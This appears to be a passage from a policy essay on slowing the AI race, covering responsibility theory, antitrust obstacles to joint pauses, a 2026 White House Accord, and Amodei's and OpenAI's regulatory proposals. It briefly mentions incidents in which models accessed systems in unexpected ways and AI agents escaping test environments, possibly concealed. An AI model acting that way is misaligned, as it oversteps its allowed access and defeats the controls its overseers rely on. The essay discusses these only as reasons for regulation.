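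Some investors have far more power than others. A fund that invests billions of dollars in a company can ask for safety conditions in return, while someone whose pension includes a few Anthropic shares can't, though she can write to the managers who vote on behalf of thousands of people like her. Investors who own shares in several AI companies have a particular interest in ending the race, because they gain little when one company takes customers from another and could lose money on all their AI shares in a disaster.

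Governments can bind all the companies in a country at once, which no company can do. But their interest is divided too, because they want the military and economic benefits of AI. Young didn't think citizens could simply leave the work to officials, who seldom act against powerful interests unless people push them.

OpenAI would notice losing a large institution as a customer far more than losing one subscriber. In the movement against sweatshops, students pressed their universities to buy clothing only from suppliers that met certain labour standards. The universities were already organised and bought in bulk, so the students didn't have to persuade every shopper. Hospitals and banks could similarly refuse to buy AI from any company that has not let an outside auditor examine it.

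The public has the greatest interest in change because it bears most of the danger. Young held that even the victims of an injustice share the responsibility for changing it, because they often know best what is wrong and have the strongest reasons to make sure that a reform works. On this view, Sandy, who may soon be homeless, shares the responsibility even though she is not at fault.

Americans can use their votes. After the November 2026 midterms, which gave the Democrats control of Congress from January, a professor of public policy told Newsweek that voters had shown they were unhappy about AI (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). People elsewhere can't vote for Congress, so McKeown's suggestion in *Individuals as Agents of Justice* is more useful to them. McKeown suggests that responsibility for justice includes taking part in global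 civil society, such as campaigns and associations that work across borders.

### When failing to act becomes a fault

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum admired Young's *Responsibility for Justice* and wrote its foreword, but she objected to a duty that only looks forward. Suppose a woman has a responsibility in January to help change an unjust structure and could do so without unreasonable sacrifice, but by December she has done nothing. Under Young's model, she has a duty to act next year. Nussbaum argued that she is also to blame for the past year, because otherwise the task always lies ahead of her and she can never fail at it.

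Young allowed criticism of people who do too little, but she wanted to avoid blame because it makes people defensive and turns their attention from the structure to their own reputations. That is a good reason to be careful about when we blame people, but it doesn't show that they are blameless.

Nussbaum's objection is especially awkward for companies that call for rules. A company that says only a law can slow the race can hardly deny that it should help pass one. It fails if it never seriously tries, but not if it tries and Congress refuses. Its record should show whether it backed particular bills, including clauses that would cost it money, and whether its lobbyists took the same position in private. It should also show whether the company has done as much of what it recommends as it can alone. Anthropic's 14-day wait counts in its favour here, although Amodei thinks the law should require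 60 to 90 days.

For now, an AI company risks little by asking for a law. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation Congress enacted. A company that expects a veto can support strict rules without expecting to obey them. Its actions when a bill has a real chance of passing will be much better evidence of whether it wants those rules.

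Young's four considerations also leave out past conduct. A chief executive who spent years fighting regulation would bear the same responsibility under them as one who arrived last week with the same power and wealth. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* similarly argues that her model plays down the American people's culpability for re-electing George W. Bush and so voting to continue the Iraq war.

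A critic can blame the structure without excusing powerful people by using both models, as Young intended. A company that helped to keep the rules weak is liable for that in the ordinary way, and it should do more than others to repair the damage. A company that only profited from weak rules that others wrote may not be to blame for them, but it can still afford to do more because of those profits.

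### The duty to organise

The industry can't decide to slow down, because it isn't organised to decide anything. Stephanie Collins argued in 2013 that an unorganised collection of people can't have a duty of its own, but each person in it can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could act. She called this a collectivisation duty.

If several strangers find someone trapped under an overturned car that takes five people to lift, none of them has a duty to lift it alone, because none of them can. But each should offer to help, respond when others offer, and lift once there are enough of them. A stranger who only says he would help if somebody organised it has not done his part.

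Companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did risk behaving like that stranger. The statement is a useful first step in an assurance game, but the next step is a specific offer. Anthropic, for example, could offer to wait 60 days before using a new model for research if three named rivals do the same, and name the people who may check compliance. If the rivals refuse, Anthropic has given up nothing. A company that never makes such an offer is therefore hard to excuse, unless the law forbids it.

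### Room to agree

Antitrust law may be an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, warns that a court could easily see a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output, one of the practices the Act most clearly targets. Even OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it might become an illegal agreement once OpenAI and the other company settled the details.

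Felstead suggests remedies for both Congress and the antitrust agencies. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts already judge some joint research by the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, but Congress could make an exception for restrictions that respond to a particular danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. Without Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore the guidance on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against withdrawing it. He is now a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

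Allowing companies to make an agreement would help most if the race is an assurance game. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, someone would also have to punish any company that broke the agreement.

Companies also have more room to cooperate under current antitrust law than their complaints might suggest. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, though only ones already released. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes an arrangement for sharing safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. A company can also ask the Justice Department in advance for its view of a specific plan, and one that blames antitrust law for its failure to act could show that it is sincere by doing so.

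### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The signatories promised internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary but "morally binding", and allows for federal legislation later. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

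The administration presented the Accord as an alternative to regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised it for favoring work with AI companies over regulating them. Basu summarized the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the task force met six signatories and agreed some with them: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that date. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's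 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should stop models accessing systems "in unexpected ways", as they had in several incidents that year.

The dates make the promises easier to check. In January anyone can ask a company whether it has hired an auditor, and which one. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are also internal, so six companies may adopt six different ones. None of these commitments limits speed, so a company could meet every deadline and still train its next model faster than any before it.

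### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei thinks voluntary promises are not enough, because one company that breaks ranks can endanger the public even if all the others behave perfectly. On 30 November he proposed five principles for legislation, which Stanton sets out:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
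2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
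5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Risk assessments, tests and evaluators mainly provide information. They can reassure a company that its rivals are being careful, but they don't by themselves make rushing less profitable. The speed limit does, because a company that finished a model early couldn't use it early to build the next one. The power to block a model does too, because, as with a licence, a company that rushed its safety work might have nothing to sell.

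Information is useful only if people can trust it. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority over the company that Anthropic lets it keep. A policy framework that Anthropic published in June would deal with part of this. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would require companies to hire evaluators with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient. An evaluator who doesn't need the company's goodwill to get the next contract can more easily write a damning report. But unless evaluators earn more, they may still hope for a job at the company.

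OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains the proposal's two principles. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence could become relative to people, and could loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

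OpenAI wants to measure progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would let companies compare their models without arguing over every benchmark. But after a model learns to predict text, developers train it further, which can make it much better at planning or hacking. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss the skills that matter most.

As Constantin notes, the proposal also does not specify the first limit, who would check the companies, or what would happen to one that broke the rules. Without checks or penalties, the agreement would depend on every company wanting to keep it.

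The two companies' proposals could have different effects on who leads the race. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If both must wait 75 days before using each new model for research, both lose the same time and the leader stays three months ahead. If instead nobody may pass a certain level of capability without proven safeguards, the leader reaches that level first, and its rival may catch up while the leader is still proving its safeguards.

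Legislators should work out who would gain from a limit before they adopt it. Anthropic, which Karpf says was ahead in September, has proposed waiting periods, while OpenAI has proposed thresholds. Each company may be recommending what it thinks is safest, and Amodei's plan would also let the government stop a leading company's model.

The table shows what the main rules and proposals required by early December 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is the source for the two state laws, and Felstead's 2025 paper is the source for the European one.

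| Rule or proposal | Is it binding? | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: evaluating the most powerful general-purpose models, reducing their risks and reporting on them | Yes, in the EU | Not directly |
| California and New York laws: safety frameworks and reports on each frontier model | Yes | Not directly |
| White House Accord: monitoring, audits and board review | No | No |
| Anthropic's evaluators and 14-day wait | No, Anthropic can drop them | Slightly |
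| Amodei's five principles | Only if Congress enacts them | Yes |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | No, companies would first have to agree on them | Yes, if companies kept to them |

### Liability and foreign rivals

Legal liability can make caution more profitable without any agreement between companies. Karpf cites Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to enforce the rules and hold the industry liable.

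No company could pay for a catastrophe, but it could pay fines for smaller failures. A large fine whenever one of its AI agents escaped a test environment would penalize a company long before a catastrophe. It would also tempt the company to hide the escape, so the fine for concealment would have to be much larger. Anthropic's June framework includes civil penalties for false statements, whistleblower protections and a duty to report serious security incidents within 15 days.

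American fines and speed limits would have little force against a company that trained and sold its models in China. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips, remote access to data centres and the chance to steal American models. He thinks a longer lead would give the democracies more time for safety. The Chinese government may reasonably see this policy as an offer of second place. If it responds by spending more on its own chips and models, the restrictions may provide more time now but make an agreement harder to reach later.

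The US and Chinese governments have made a modest start. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It wouldn't slow AI development in either country, but officials who had used it to exchange accurate reports would have some basis for trusting each other about limits on the speed of development.

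### Who writes the rules

Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the AI industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make its rivals adopt testing and auditing practices it already has. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had led people to accuse it of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to serve the companies they are supposed to control.

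A rule can suit the company that proposes it and still be good. An airline that maintains its planes well has a selfish reason to want inspections, and passengers should want them too. A company's support for a rule is more revealing when the rule would burden the company. The longer waiting period Amodei wants in law would burden Anthropic considerably, which is some evidence of sincerity. But a wait that applied to everyone would also protect Anthropic's lead.

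Newcomers have a stronger complaint, because a test that costs $20 million is a minor expense for a company with billions but would ruin a small start-up. Legislators can largely avoid this by applying the strictest rules only to frontier models, since anyone who can afford to train one can probably afford to test it. Legislators will also need independent advice. Cohen told Newsweek it was important to have AI expertise that AI companies don't own. Buddeberg would go further and open the discussion to everyone affected, so that the outcome isn't left to lobbyists or the market alone.

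### Whether coordination concentrates power

Competition also does some good. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentrated power. A few companies that jointly decided how fast AI could advance would have enormous influence over everyone else. They might also use a safety agreement to keep out newcomers or raise prices, which is why such agreements draw scrutiny under antitrust law. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought concentrated power was about as likely as competition to cause a catastrophe, so replacing the race with a cartel might not make the public any safer.

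Giving a government the power to block any model has its own dangers, because officials could use it to punish a company that refused to work with the military or to reward one that flattered the president. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Companies should also be able to challenge decisions in court.

Companies could agree on speed, for example by keeping to the same waiting period, and still compete on price, reliability and customer service. The agreement would be less dangerous if its terms were public, any company that met them could join, and it expired unless an elected body renewed it.

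Legislation is the better remedy, provided it includes real checks on the officials who enforce it, because the public would have more say over limits set by a legislature than over limits the companies agreed among themselves. But if Cohen is right about a veto, a strong federal law may not come before the next president takes office in 2029. Until then, a narrow agreement between the companies, with the government's permission and under public supervision, may be the best Americans can get. A company that opposed both the law and the agreement could no longer say it was waiting for others to act.
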